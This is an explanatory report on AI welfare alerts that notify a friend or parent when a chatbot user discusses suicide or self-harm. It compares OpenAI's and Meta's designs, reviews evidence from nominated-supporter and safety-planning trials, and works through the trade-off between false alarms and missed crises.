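# Friends and relatives as recipients of AI welfare alerts: whether it helps and what it costs them

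## How an AI welfare alert reaches a friend

An AI welfare alert is a message that an AI service sends to someone other than the user when it judges that the user may be at risk of suicide or self-harm. This report calls the layperson who receives the alert, such as a friend, relative or parent, the contact. It calls the user the person at risk, even if the service misread the conversation. OpenAI began sending these alerts to parents of teenagers in September 2025 and extended them to contacts chosen by adult users in May 2026. Meta began sending alerts to parents in July 2026. No published trial appears to have tested whether any of these alerts help. Almost all public information about them comes from the two companies, so it is good evidence of how the alerts are designed but weak evidence of how they work in practice.

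The adult version is Trusted Contact, an opt-in feature of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT that lets an adult name another adult for OpenAI to alert. A friend who has accepted the role would get a short message by email, text message, WhatsApp or inside the ChatGPT app. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the main help page for the feature, includes a sample. The sample names the person and says they "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern". It explains that the contact is getting the message because the person listed them, and that its purpose is for the contact to reach out. The rest of the message gives notes on how to help and states that the contact is not responsible for keeping the person safe, that the system may have misinterpreted the conversation, and that anyone worried about immediate safety should call the emergency services or a crisis helpline.

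The sample message has no extract from the chat, and its only indication of timing is the word "recently". Suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life) ranges from a passing thought to a worked-out plan, and the message doesn't indicate where the person falls in that range.

### The steps behind the message

An adult ChatGPT user (18 or over, or 19 in South Korea) first names another adult as their contact in the settings menu, possibly months before any alert. Each account can have only one contact. The user must provide the contact's email address and can add a phone number, which OpenAI strongly recommends. The feature works on personal accounts in most countries, but not in the shared workspaces that OpenAI sells to businesses and universities. OpenAI suggests talking to the friend before adding them and offers wording for the conversation.

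ChatGPT then sends the friend an invitation with the user's name and contact details and an explanation of the role. The friend has one week to accept and does not need a ChatGPT account. If they decline or don't respond in time, the feature stays off and ChatGPT tells the user, who can choose someone else. According to OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact*, the friend only has to open the invitation, read about the role and select "Accept". They can withdraw at any time. The best thing about the design is that both adults must agree before any alert can go out. But the friend agrees to something fairly abstract after reading a short explanation, which they may have forgotten long before an alert arrives.

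From then on, OpenAI's automated systems look for signs of serious risk in the user's conversations. If they flag one, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify their contact. According to OpenAI's launch announcement of 7 May, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact themselves and suggests ways to begin. A person at OpenAI then reviews the conversation. According to the help page, no reviewer will read the conversation and no alert will go out unless the user has seen the notice.

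The person at risk always sees a notice before the friend gets an alert, and so has a chance to call the friend first. Some people will then wait for an alert that never comes because the reviewers decided against it. Others may decide they don't want the friend to know. Users can remove their contact in settings at any time, but OpenAI does not explain in its announcement or help page whether doing so during a review would stop the alert.

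OpenAI describes the reviewers as a small team of specially trained people and aims to finish each review in under one hour. That target covers only OpenAI's part of the process, and a message sent within the hour can still go unread until morning. OpenAI says that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service and that users should not rely on it alone. Neither the announcement nor the help page specifies the reviewers' qualifications or what makes a concern "serious".

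If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact gets the brief message and no transcript. The system can send a false alarm, meaning an alert about someone at lower risk than the alert implied, or miss a crisis by sending no alert when the conversation showed a serious risk. OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not reflect exactly what someone is experiencing, but it gives no error rates in these documents.

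OpenAI has also described the alert's trigger inconsistently. In the May announcement, it refers throughout to self-harm. Its systems look for users who may have discussed "harming themselves", and the contact is told that self-harm came up. The later help pages and the sample message refer to suicide instead. People sometimes injure themselves with no wish to die, and a user who talked about that would seem to fall within the announcement's wording but perhaps not the help pages'. OpenAI may have narrowed the trigger after launch or only changed its wording, and the help pages don't explain which. For the contact, a message about suicide is considerably more frightening to open.

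### Who has it switched on

The British charity Samaritans tried alerting friends in 2014 with Samaritans Radar, an app that flagged worrying tweets to the author's followers. OpenAI introduced alerts for parents before extending the idea to adults. Its post *An update on our mental health-related work* (27 February 2026) promised a trusted contact feature for adults "soon", and reported that a court had brought a number of mental-health-related lawsuits over ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. When OpenAI released the feature in May, it argued that social connection is among the most important protections against suicide, and named the American Psychological Association among the organisations it had worked with. That argument is a reason to think that contact with a friend helps, but it doesn't show whether a message from a software company brings about the right sort of contact.

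It is unclear how many people Trusted Contact covers. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million ChatGPT users a week discuss suicide or self-harm. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no figures. However, NPR's reporter, who used ChatGPT, had never come across it, nor had her editor or several other users they asked. A colleague who opened a new account saw no prompt about it. When the reporter asked ChatGPT's voice version about the feature, its first reply suggested that she was thinking of a different app. In September 2026, Trusted Contact did not work in voice conversations, although OpenAI said it was working on that.

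OpenAI also told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact to someone who is typing in evident distress. This is better than nothing, but it comes late, because nobody can be alerted until the friend has found, read and accepted the invitation. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who tried the setup steps, found them simple but thought they might be harder for someone very upset. In focus groups, members of the peer support groups she helps run had asked for something like it, a person they could name in advance while thinking clearly.

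Those people already talk about their suicidal thoughts. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expected more reluctance from people who have never told anyone. She pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe others would be better off without them, which psychologists call perceived burdensomeness. Someone who feels that way has a reason not to name a friend as a contact. So the people who sign up may well be those who need the alerts least, though without figures from OpenAI this is a guess.

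### Alerts that go to parents

Alerts for minors came first, and they rest on a different kind of consent. OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September 2025. *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua* (2025), the Indonesian edition of its launch announcement, describes the original alert process. Once a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts, a small team reviews any situation in which automated systems detect potential harm. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and push alert. The company acknowledged at launch that it would sometimes alert parents when there was no real danger, but argued that this was better than staying silent.

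OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that either the parent or the teenager can send the invitation to link accounts, the other has to accept, and either can unlink later. ChatGPT tells the parent if the teenager unlinks. Linking the accounts turns the alerts on by default, so a teenager who agrees to the link accepts them along with quiet hours and content filters, whereas an adult who sets up Trusted Contact agrees only to the alerts. The help page doesn't mention notifying the teenager before a reviewer reads the conversation, a step that gives adults a head start.

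OpenAI has since widened these alerts twice. In July 2026 it added cases in which it had deactivated a linked teenager's account over violent threats or acts of violence. OpenAI's reasoning, in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), was that parents should know when something serious has happened and be able to step in early. On 18 August, in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it announced alerts related to eating disorders. The current help page lists three grounds for an alert, whereas an earlier version, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, listed only self-harm and violence. Parents now have to read a notification with some care, because it may have nothing to do with suicide. Only the alerts about self-harm are AI welfare alerts in the strict sense.

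When a linked user turns 18 and OpenAI identifies them as an adult, the link ends and the parent's alerts stop. Nobody receives alerts after that until the new adult finds Trusted Contact and chooses someone, and that person accepts.

Meta's alerts cover conversations with Meta AI, the company's assistant. In April 2026, Meta was already showing parents the general topics their teenagers raised with the assistant, and it said that alerts about suicide and self-harm were coming (*Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*, 2026). The alerts launched in July in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and Meta promised to extend them to supervising parents everywhere by the end of the year. To receive them, a parent has to turn on Meta's supervision tools and link the teenager's account (Vikhyat, *Meta AI can now alert parents when teens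 discuss self-harm*).

Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) gives more detail about the trigger than OpenAI does. A dedicated AI system looks for chats in which a teenager clearly refers to hurting themselves, even if the reference is subtle. A person checks every flagged chat before an alert goes out, but Meta ties this check to the period in which it is still improving its detection, so it could drop the check later. Meta alerts the parent even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous, and admits that some of these alerts will have no real cause. Parents get expert resources along with the alert. Scripps News asked parents in October whether they feel ready for the conversation (*Interactive*, 2026).

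The table compares the three designs, using the descriptions that OpenAI and Meta have published.

| | Trusted Contact | ChatGPT parental notifications | Meta AI parent alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the contact | The adult user, who names one other adult | Parent or teenager sends the invitation; one parent or guardian per teenager | The parent, by setting up supervision |
| Who consents | Both adults | Both, by linking accounts; alerts are then on by default | The parent; the announcement mentions no separate consent by the teenager |
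| What triggers the alert | Talk of suicide that reviewers think may be a serious safety concern | A serious self-harm concern, possible disordered eating, or an account deactivated over violence | A chat that suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm, including ambiguous cases |
| What it says | That the person discussed suicide in a concerning way, and to reach out; no transcript | The type of concern, any action on the account, and sources of support; no transcript | That the teenager may be at risk, with expert resources; Meta's announcement has no sample wording |

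Independent testing is needed to establish how often these systems work as described. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a personal blog post by Brinsa, mentions one test in which ChatGPT sent no warning to two of four linked parent accounts during deliberately high-risk conversations.

### Other AI companies

Google had nothing comparable on the market in early November 2026. Bell and Richardson (2026), in *An update on our mental health work*, wrote that when Google's assistant Gemini recognises a possible crisis, it shows the user a one-touch way to call, text or chat with a crisis line, and keeps that option visible for the rest of the conversation. They did not mention alerting anyone else. On 6 November, Schenck (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, reported finding text for a new banner in the code of Google's Android app. The banner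 would tell a child that safety notifications are on and that a parent will hear about chats related to hurting themselves. Such code often precedes a launch, but Google may never release the feature. Schenck also wondered whether the banner might stop teenagers from mentioning their troubles to the chatbot, and so leave parents knowing less.

Anthropic restricts its assistant Claude to adults and disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026), so an alert for parents would make little sense there. Anthropic could offer adults a feature like Trusted Contact, but the ABC report does not mention one. It is unclear whether Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional personas, ever alerted anyone's family. Brinsa reports that Character.AI is in bankruptcy and that a bidder has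 offered $10 million for a package that includes users' chat histories.

### What a friend lacks that a crisis worker has

An alert gives a friend work otherwise done by professionals or trained volunteers. People who answer crisis lines have usually practised the conversation many times before they take a call, while the friend has only had to read an invitation to be a contact. OpenAI publishes advice on what to say, but nobody checks that contacts have read it, and many will first look at it after an alert arrives.

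A crisis worker is already talking to the person, who in most cases chose to get in touch. The friend has to start the conversation knowing only that suicide came up in some way, and the person may be embarrassed or angry that the friend knows.

Friends also have less authority than crisis services. A crisis service generally has procedures for bringing in emergency responders, and somebody senior to consult about when to do it. A friend can ring the emergency number like any other member of the public. That may lead to a welfare check, a visit by police or another emergency service to see whether someone is safe, but the friend can't control who turns up or how they behave. A friend also can't make anyone answer the phone. Meta is building a way to alert emergency services directly when a Meta AI conversation suggests an imminent risk, modelled on the more than 19,000 referrals it made from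 Facebook and Instagram in the previous year. OpenAI's published account of Trusted Contact includes no such step, so once the message goes out, it is up to the contact to act.

Trusted Contact depends on one person, who may be asleep, on a plane or in trouble themselves, whereas a crisis line has workers on shift and another can answer if one is busy. Crisis line workers also have colleagues to talk to afterwards and a shift that ends, while the friend may live with the person at risk. A parent is somewhere in between, with no more training than a friend, but is legally responsible for the child and usually lives with them.

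Friends have advantages that crisis lines lack. They know what the person is normally like, whether two days of silence is ordinary, and who else to ring, and they can visit. Alerting a friend relies on the assumption that these advantages outweigh the lack of training and backup. Nobody has tested that assumption directly, so the evidence has to come from related fields.

The research closest to Trusted Contact is on nominated supporters, people whom someone at risk has named in advance as a source of help. In that research, though, people often choose their supporters with a clinician's guidance rather than in a settings menu. Research on gatekeepers, non-specialists in a school, workplace or community who are well placed to notice someone at risk and guide them to help, shows what short courses can teach a layperson, but Trusted Contact requires no course. Studies of carers measure caregiver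 burden, the practical, emotional, social and financial strain of looking after someone, but mostly among people who have been doing it for months or years rather than friends who have just received a text message.

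## Whom to name as the contact, and whether naming someone helps

The trials closest to Trusted Contact tested the Youth-Nominated Support Team, psychologist Cheryl King's University of Michigan programme for teenagers leaving psychiatric hospital. The teenagers name adults they trust, and staff teach those adults how to help. Years later, far fewer of the teenagers with a support team had died than of those without one. This result is encouraging, but it is based on 15 deaths in total, and King's staff gave the adults much more help than any AI company gives a contact.

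### The Youth-Nominated Support Team trials

In the first trial, *Youth-Nominated Support Team for suicidal adolescents (Version 1)*, King and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned 289 suicidal adolescents in hospital, 197 of them girls, to usual treatment with or without a support team. After six months the teams had made no overall difference to suicidal ideation or suicide attempts. Girls with a team reported a larger fall in ideation than other girls, but only when the researchers analysed participants by the treatment they had actually received. That is weaker evidence, because people who complete a programme may differ from those who drop out.

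King then revised the programme. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme reviews, the second version ran for three months instead of six and accepted only adults as supporters. The first had also let each teenager name one peer. The second trial enrolled 448 patients aged 13 to 17 at two US hospitals between 2002 and 2005. All had attempted suicide or had serious suicidal thoughts in the previous four weeks. King's team gave 223 of them the programme as well as usual treatment, and gave the other 225 only usual treatment.

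A mental health professional helped each teenager choose which adults to name. According to Social Work Today, staff encouraged the teenagers to name up to four, including a relative, someone from school and someone from the wider community. Parents could veto a name. On average, each teenager named 3.4 adults, and about three-quarters of the teenagers included a parent.

Each adult then had a teaching session of about an hour on the teenager's diagnosis and treatment plan, the warning signs of suicide, how to talk with an adolescent, and how to reach emergency services. For the next three months, a specialist phoned every adult once a week. The adults agreed to check in with the teenager weekly, to listen, and to encourage them to keep going to treatment. Staff told the adults not to feel responsible for what the teenager did. "We're not asking them to be mental health professionals," King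 said in Undark's *A Friends-and-Family Intervention for Preventing Teen Suicide* (2019).

Even with this support, the adults did less than King had planned. The National Mentoring Resource Center's *Youth-Nominated Support Team* reports an average of 9.5 contacts per adult over the 12 weeks, most of them in person. Almost a third of the teenagers had fewer than two adults who stayed in touch throughout.

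King and colleagues published disappointing first-year results in 2009. Among teenagers who had attempted suicide more than once, suicidal thoughts fell faster in the first six weeks for those in the programme, but the advantage did not last. The programme had no effect on suicide attempts. King's team wondered whether it had been too limited to change these teenagers' course. CrimeSolutions rated the programme "No Effects" in 2014.

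### Two deaths against thirteen

The evidence changed in 2019, when King, Arango and colleagues published *Association of the Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents*. They checked US national death records for all 448 participants, 11 to 14 years after their time in hospital. Thirteen people in the usual-treatment group had died, compared with two in the programme group. The death rate was 6.62 times as high with usual treatment, but the 95% confidence interval was 1.49 to 29.35, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

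An interval that wide is expected with so few deaths. If two of the 13 deaths had happened in the programme group instead, the count would have been 11 against 4, and the difference would no longer be statistically significant by the usual test. Chance could easily cause a shift of two deaths over more than a decade.

Coroners ruled four of the deaths suicides, three in the usual-treatment group and one in the programme group, which is far too few to show a difference. If those were the true long-term suicide rates, a trial would need about 1,800 people in each group to detect the gap reliably, roughly eight times as many as King had. Most of the difference in total deaths came from nine drug-related deaths, all in the usual-treatment group. The intent behind some of these was unclear, and adding those to the suicides gives eight deaths in the usual-treatment group and one in the programme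 group, a statistically significant difference.

King's team also did not decide to look at deaths until the trial was over. The trial's registration, as copied in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents*, lists assessments of suicidal thoughts, attempts, depression and treatment adherence over 12 months, but not mortality. Researchers who examine many outcomes will sometimes find a striking one by chance. *Evidence Summary for the Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II Program* (2019), by the US philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures, judged the trial well conducted but warned of a possible false positive for this reason and called for a repeat. In *Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention and Long-Term Mortality*, the US Suicide Prevention Resource Center wrote that the small number of deaths made it very difficult to draw conclusions.

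Other trials don't settle the question. *Mortality in adolescents after therapeutic intervention for self‐harm* (Mughal, Young and colleagues, 2025) pooled 24 trials, including both of King's, and found no significant effect on deaths. There were 6 deaths in the treated groups and 15 in the comparison groups, and 18 of the trials recorded none. All of the apparent benefit comes from King's second trial, which had 2 of the deaths in the treated groups and 13 of those in the comparison groups. Without that trial, there were 4 deaths in the treated groups and 2 in the comparison groups.

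The programme could plausibly have reduced deaths by leading teenagers to get more treatment. Over the first year, those in the programme attended an average of 26.2 psychotherapy sessions, against 22.5 in the other group, and 12.1% received outpatient drug or alcohol treatment, against 6.0%. King suggested to Undark that small effects like these can have "ripple effects" later. This seems reasonable, since drug-related deaths made up most of the gap in deaths between the groups. However, Arnold Ventures found that the programme group had reported more alcohol and drug use at the start, which could account for some of the extra treatment.

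The mortality result is a good reason to repeat the trial, but it gives much less support for expecting an AI welfare alert to save lives.

### What an alert leaves out

Like King's programme, Trusted Contact lets the person at risk name the supporter. Martin Webber, a professor of social work at the University of York, told Undark that this choice matters because people get little support from helpers imposed on them.

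AI welfare alerts lack most of the other features of King's programme. King's supporters knew the diagnosis and the treatment plan. They could raise their worries with a professional every week, and they saw the teenager regularly whether or not anything had gone wrong. A contact for an AI alert may hear nothing for a year and then receive a message about suicide. In a talk quoted by Michigan Medicine, King said that the adults in teenagers' lives want to help, "but they need help to do so". Staff in her programme spent most of their time providing that help.

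The people at risk differ too. All the teenagers in the trials had been in hospital and had treatment to go back to, and their supporters could encourage them to do so. Many ChatGPT users who discuss suicide will be adults who aren't in treatment, and their contacts may have to help them find it.

Unlike King's programme, an alert prompts the contact at the time when someone may be in danger. King's supporters had to notice trouble themselves or be told about it. A well-timed prompt might help a lot, but the trials cannot show how much. University of Michigan Medical School's *Youth-Nominated Support Team* describes even the original programme as still being tested and open only to young people recruited at selected hospitals and emergency departments.

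### Safety plans that list people to call

Many people at risk of suicide have already named someone in a safety plan, a short written list of things to do as a crisis builds. The psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown designed the standard version, which a patient and clinician usually write together. *The experiences of consumers, clinicians and support persons* (O'Connor, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes its six steps. The person lists their warning signs, then things they can do alone to cope, then people who can distract them from suicidal thoughts, then trusted relatives or friends they can ask for help with the crisis itself. The last two steps list professional services and ways to make the person's surroundings safer.

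Stanley and Brown usefully distinguish between distraction and help. A friend can be good company on a bad evening without knowing why the person called, but may be a poor choice for a conversation about suicide. Trusted Contact calls for someone who can have that conversation.

The evidence for safety plans in adults is fairly good, though studies have tested the plan as a whole rather than its separate parts. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* summarises a study by Stanley and colleagues of 1,640 emergency patients at five US veterans' hospitals. Over six months, patients who received a safety plan and follow-up telephone calls were about 45% less likely to engage in suicidal behaviour than those who received usual care, and about twice as likely to attend an outpatient mental health appointment. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may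 have differed in other ways. O'Connor and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of six studies that also found less suicidal behaviour, but no reduction in suicidal ideation.

Results for young people are weaker. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) pooled five studies of safety planning as a stand-alone treatment and found no association with less suicidal ideation, fewer attempts or fewer returns to hospital. The studies were small and had a moderate to high risk of bias, so they may have missed a benefit. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a review of the wider literature, suggests that plans work better alongside follow-up calls and continuing care than alone.

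None of this research isolates the effect of writing down a friend's name, and very little of it is about the friend. O'Connor and colleagues searched for studies of what people thought of safety planning and found ten. Only seven of the 243 participants were supporters.

A safety plan also lets the person at risk decide whom to call, when, and how much to say. With an AI welfare alert, the company sends the first message and the friend makes the call. This could help someone who can't bring themselves to pick up the phone, but studies of safety plans didn't test it. Someone who uses Trusted Contact would still do well to write a safety plan, since they can use it even if the detection system misses the crisis.

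### Friend, partner or parent

OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* recommends a relative or close friend with whom the user has an ongoing relationship, someone they can be honest with, can usually reach, and expect to respond with care. No trial has compared one kind of contact with another, so the choice depends on what each could probably do.

A parent often has the most time and the strongest wish to help. Michele Berk, a clinical researcher at Stanford, told Undark that parents can watch a teenager closely, make the home safer and call an ambulance. Berk also pointed out that family conflict is a risk factor for suicide in teenagers. Undark describes a 16-year-old whose parents watched him almost constantly after he left hospital. His therapist saw the mother become overbearing and the son withdraw, which worried the mother even more. An adult who lives with their parents,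 or depends on them for money, could easily enter the same cycle after an alert.

A partner is usually the easiest person to reach and may be in the next room. But trouble with the partner may be what the user has been discussing with the chatbot. Couples also separate, and a former partner remains the contact until somebody changes the setting. Anyone who names a partner should check the setting after a serious falling-out.

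A friend has less authority and may live far away, but the person may find it easier to tell a friend the truth. Young people don't favour one group. In the studies that *The self-perceived needs of adolescents with suicidal behaviour* reviewed, they counted parents, friends, other adults and professionals among their supportive contacts.

How the two people behave when things go wrong probably matters more than how close they are. The best contact is someone whose call the person would answer on a very bad night, and who could listen without panicking or starting an argument. It also helps if the contact can get to the person or knows somebody who can. The contact should not be in crisis themselves.

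### One contact or several

Trusted Contact allows one contact per account, whereas the teenagers in King's trial averaged more than three supporters each and safety plans normally have room for several names. Naming several people is useful because some may lose touch, as many supporters in King's trial did within three months despite having training and a weekly call from a professional.

Naming a second or third contact might make a quick response more likely. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each contact has a 60% chance of seeing an alert and responding within an hour. With one contact, the person has a 40% chance of hearing from nobody in that time. With three contacts who respond independently, the chance falls to about 6%.

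Real contacts would not respond independently. Three friends might all be asleep, or each might assume that one of the others had called. Naming more contacts also means that more people learn something very private, perhaps because of a false alarm. The best arrangement may be a first contact and a reserve who gets a message only if the first doesn't respond. OpenAI doesn't offer this, but users can set up something similar by telling their contact about one other friend and giving each of them the other's number.

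### How to ask

OpenAI suggests talking to the friend privately before sending the invitation, and offers sample wording that it says is based on expert advice. In one example, the user explains that they find it hard to ask for help when things are bad, then asks, "Would you feel comfortable being that person for me?" In others, the user asks how the friend feels about the idea and requests a particular kind of check-in, such as a phone call. This wording is good because it lets the friend say no and settles a practical detail in advance.

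But none of the sample sentences mentions suicide, only "having a hard time" and needing a check-in. A friend could agree, expecting to hear from ChatGPT after a bad week at work, and later open a message about suicide. The person asking should use the word "suicide" at least once. They could say that the alert is for times when they may be thinking about suicide, that they are not in danger at the moment (if that is true), and that they would like the friend to ring first and text if there is no answer.

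This conversation is easier during a calm period. Someone in danger needs immediate help from a person, and a feature that gives a friend up to a week to accept can't provide it.

### What the contact should know before accepting

The invitation explains the role, but the friend also needs information that only the person at risk can give. In King's programme the adults learned about the teenager's difficulties, the treatment plan and why the teenager had chosen them. An adult contact should know the person's current address, how to reach any doctor or therapist they have, and who else knows. They should also know what has helped in the past and what the person would hate, but they don't need a full psychiatric history. If the two agree in advance on what the contact will do when nobody answers the phone, the contact will have less to decide while frightened.

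The friend should also understand that an alert can be wrong, that it will not include the conversation, and that a long time without an alert does not prove that the person is well. They should know that being a contact doesn't mean being on call. Before accepting, they may reasonably want to know whether doing so could create a legal duty.

The user enters the friend's details and ticks a consent box before the invitation goes out, so OpenAI has those details before the friend has agreed to anything. OpenAI does not explain in its instructions for users what the consent box covers, or how long it keeps the details of someone who declines. Asking the friend first is good manners, and it lets them agree to the company having their details beforehand.

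To change those details, such as a phone number, the user has to remove the contact and add them again. The contact gets a notice of removal, then a new invitation, and has another week to accept. Until they do, nobody will receive an alert. If the user doesn't explain, the contact could easily take the notice as a rejection and miss the invitation.

### How to decline

The feature stays off whether the friend declines the invitation or ignores it. Ignoring it is worse, because the person at risk learns from an app that the friend did not reply, and may take this as proof that they asked too much.

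It is kinder to decline quickly and in person, and to offer something else. A friend might say that they switch their phone off at night, or that they are struggling themselves and would worry about missing a message, but that they would like to have dinner every Thursday. King's supporters were supposed to provide regular contact of this kind, so the offer is a real form of support. With only one place available, a friend who accepts reluctantly also keeps out someone more willing. The same applies to a contact who accepted in good faith but can no longer do it, and they should tell the person before withdrawing in the app.

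Anyone invited to be a contact should ask how the person inviting them is doing now, whether or not they accept the role. The invitation may be the first hint that person has given anyone that something is wrong.

### When the named person could be dangerous

Some people would use an alert against the person at risk. A controlling partner might treat it as evidence that the person is unstable, or as a reason to watch them more closely. A relative might punish or ridicule them, or tell the whole family. A partner could also pressure someone into naming them as the contact.

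In King's programme a professional helped with the choice, and parents had to approve it. But the National Mentoring Resource Center points out that parents may have steered some teams towards people the teenagers found less helpful, and that a programme like this could increase a young person's contact with a support system that was already doing harm. With Trusted Contact, only the user assesses the person they name. Jennifer Lockman, the Alabama psychologist whom NPR interviewed in September, said that a chatbot can't replicate working out suitable contacts with a trained mental health provider. A user who has a therapist should discuss the choice with them.

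OpenAI notifies contacts when a user removes them. In most friendships this is a courtesy, but in an abusive relationship the abuser learns that the user is pulling away. A user in that position may want advice from a domestic abuse service before changing the setting. OpenAI could reduce the danger by letting users remove a contact silently, though a friend who didn't know about the removal might keep relying on alerts that won't come. A silent option still seems better on balance, because that friend can call the user, and an abuser who is notified may retaliate.

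### People who name nobody

All of this advice assumes that the person is willing to name someone. Perceived burdensomeness, the feeling of being a burden on others, makes that less likely. *Interpersonal Predictors of Suicide Ideation and Attempt Among Middle Adolescents* outlines the psychologist Thomas Joiner's interpersonal theory of suicide, which holds that this feeling contributes to the wish to die. So does thwarted belongingness, the feeling of having no real connection to others. The theory's third element, acquired capability, concerns the ability to act on that wish.

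People who believe they are a burden can be wrong about how others feel. A son may be certain that a call would ruin his mother's week when she badly wants to hear from him. To him, naming her as a contact looks like giving her another problem. If he does name her and an alert goes out, her worry may seem to confirm that he is a burden. King's team suggested that their own programme, which had several adults check on each teenager, might have made some teenagers feel like more of a burden, though they had no data to show that it did.

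Other fears could also discourage people from turning on alerts. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who tried the Trusted Contact setup for NPR, has had suicidal thoughts herself. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025), an interview with the psychiatrist Allen Frances, she said that many people keep such thoughts secret because they fear judgement, different treatment or losing control over their own choices. Confiding in a chatbot seems to carry none of these risks, but turning on alerts brings some of them back.

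Sophie Rottenberg's case shows that a person can have close relationships and still tell nobody how bad things are. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, confided for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and by late November 2024 she had used the word depression. She died by suicide in February 2025. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, told NPR that neither Rottenberg's parents nor her best friend had known how bad things were, and that her human therapist had no idea she was suicidal. Months later, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of the ChatGPT conversations on her laptop.

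Trusted Contact did not exist at the time. Rottenberg had at least three people she could have named, and an alert to any of them would have told them something they didn't know. But she would have had to choose one of them in advance and leave the feature on, and nobody can know whether she would have. Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to others. She may be right, but one case can't establish it, and neither the chatbot nor the lack of an alert is enough to explain Rottenberg's death.

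The way OpenAI presents the feature probably makes the problem worse. In NPR's September test, ChatGPT prompted a new user to choose a voice, but not a person to alert. When the reporter asked what happens to a user who doesn't know about the feature, ChatGPT replied that "nothing happens" unless they have set it up. NPR compared the ideal with the emergency contact that patients give at a doctor's surgery. Every patient fills in the same form, so giving a name doesn't feel like admitting to a problem.

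A routine question like that would probably reach some people who would never search the settings for a suicide feature, but not everyone. Lockman doubted that a chatbot could help people overcome their reluctance to involve others, but still saw the feature as another chance to connect them with human support. That seems fair. Someone who has nobody to name, or can't bring themselves to name anyone, needs help that doesn't depend on a friend, such as a crisis line or a peer support group.

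### The trial still needed

Comparing ChatGPT users who have a trusted contact with users who don't would be misleading. Those who sign up have someone to name and are willing to name them, so they are probably at lower risk to begin with. To find out whether alerts help, researchers would have to assign them at random.

Suppose they recruit people who have recently shown signs of suicide risk and whose chosen contacts have agreed to take part. Half would have alerts switched on. The other half would get only the chatbot's usual advice and crisis line numbers. Suppose also that 2.0% of people without alerts attempt suicide during the study, and that alerts reduce this to 1.5%. That would be a fall of a quarter, an impressive result for a text message. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

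n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two attempt rates, 0.020 and 0.015. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The required sample is about 10,800 people in each group, or 21,600 altogether, which is 48 times the size of King's second trial.

An ethics committee might object to withholding alerts from people who want them. Researchers could instead leave the feature open to everyone and randomly choose which users see a prompt to enrol. But most people ignore prompts. If the prompt raises enrolment by 10 percentage points, only one person in ten has a contact because of it, and the difference in attempts between the two groups shrinks from 0.5 percentage points to 0.05. Because the sample-size formula squares that difference, the trial would need over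 a hundred times as many people, about 1.2 million in each group.

OpenAI is one of the few organisations with enough users to study this, but it can't tell from its own records who goes on to attempt suicide. It would need participants' consent to survey them or consult their health records, and probably an independent team to analyse the data.

A smaller trial could start sooner. Every participant would have alerts, but researchers would randomly offer half of the contacts a version of King's teaching session and a follow-up call from a professional. They could measure whether the contact reached the person within a day, whether the person got care, whether the person felt like more of a burden afterwards, and how the contact was coping. A few hundred pairs might be enough to show large differences. These outcomes would be an imperfect guide to whether alerts prevent deaths, since King's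 programme showed almost no benefit after a year but a large difference in mortality a decade later.

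## When to send an alert, given false alarms and missed crises

A company that runs AI welfare alerts has to decide how worrying a conversation must be before it messages someone's friend. Lowering that threshold catches more people in serious trouble, but it also sends more contacts a frightening message about someone who was in no danger. A better detector can reduce both missed crises and false alarms, but with any given detector the company can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

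A detector's sensitivity is the share of people at risk it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of everyone else it flags by mistake. The positive predictive value is the share of flags, or of alerts, that are correct. It matters most to a contact because it is the chance that an alert they receive is right, and it depends heavily on how common the problem is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the task, in a footnote, to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

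### A worked example

In the same post, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure, and that its estimate might change significantly. The estimate is now more than a year old.

Suppose a million users have alerts switched on and the 0.15% applies to them too. That gives 1,500 people a week with explicit signs and 998,500 without. Every other rate here is an assumption, chosen to show the arithmetic. Say the detector flags 80% of the first group and 0.1% of the second, and human reviewers then keep 90% of the correct flags and 20% of the wrong ones.

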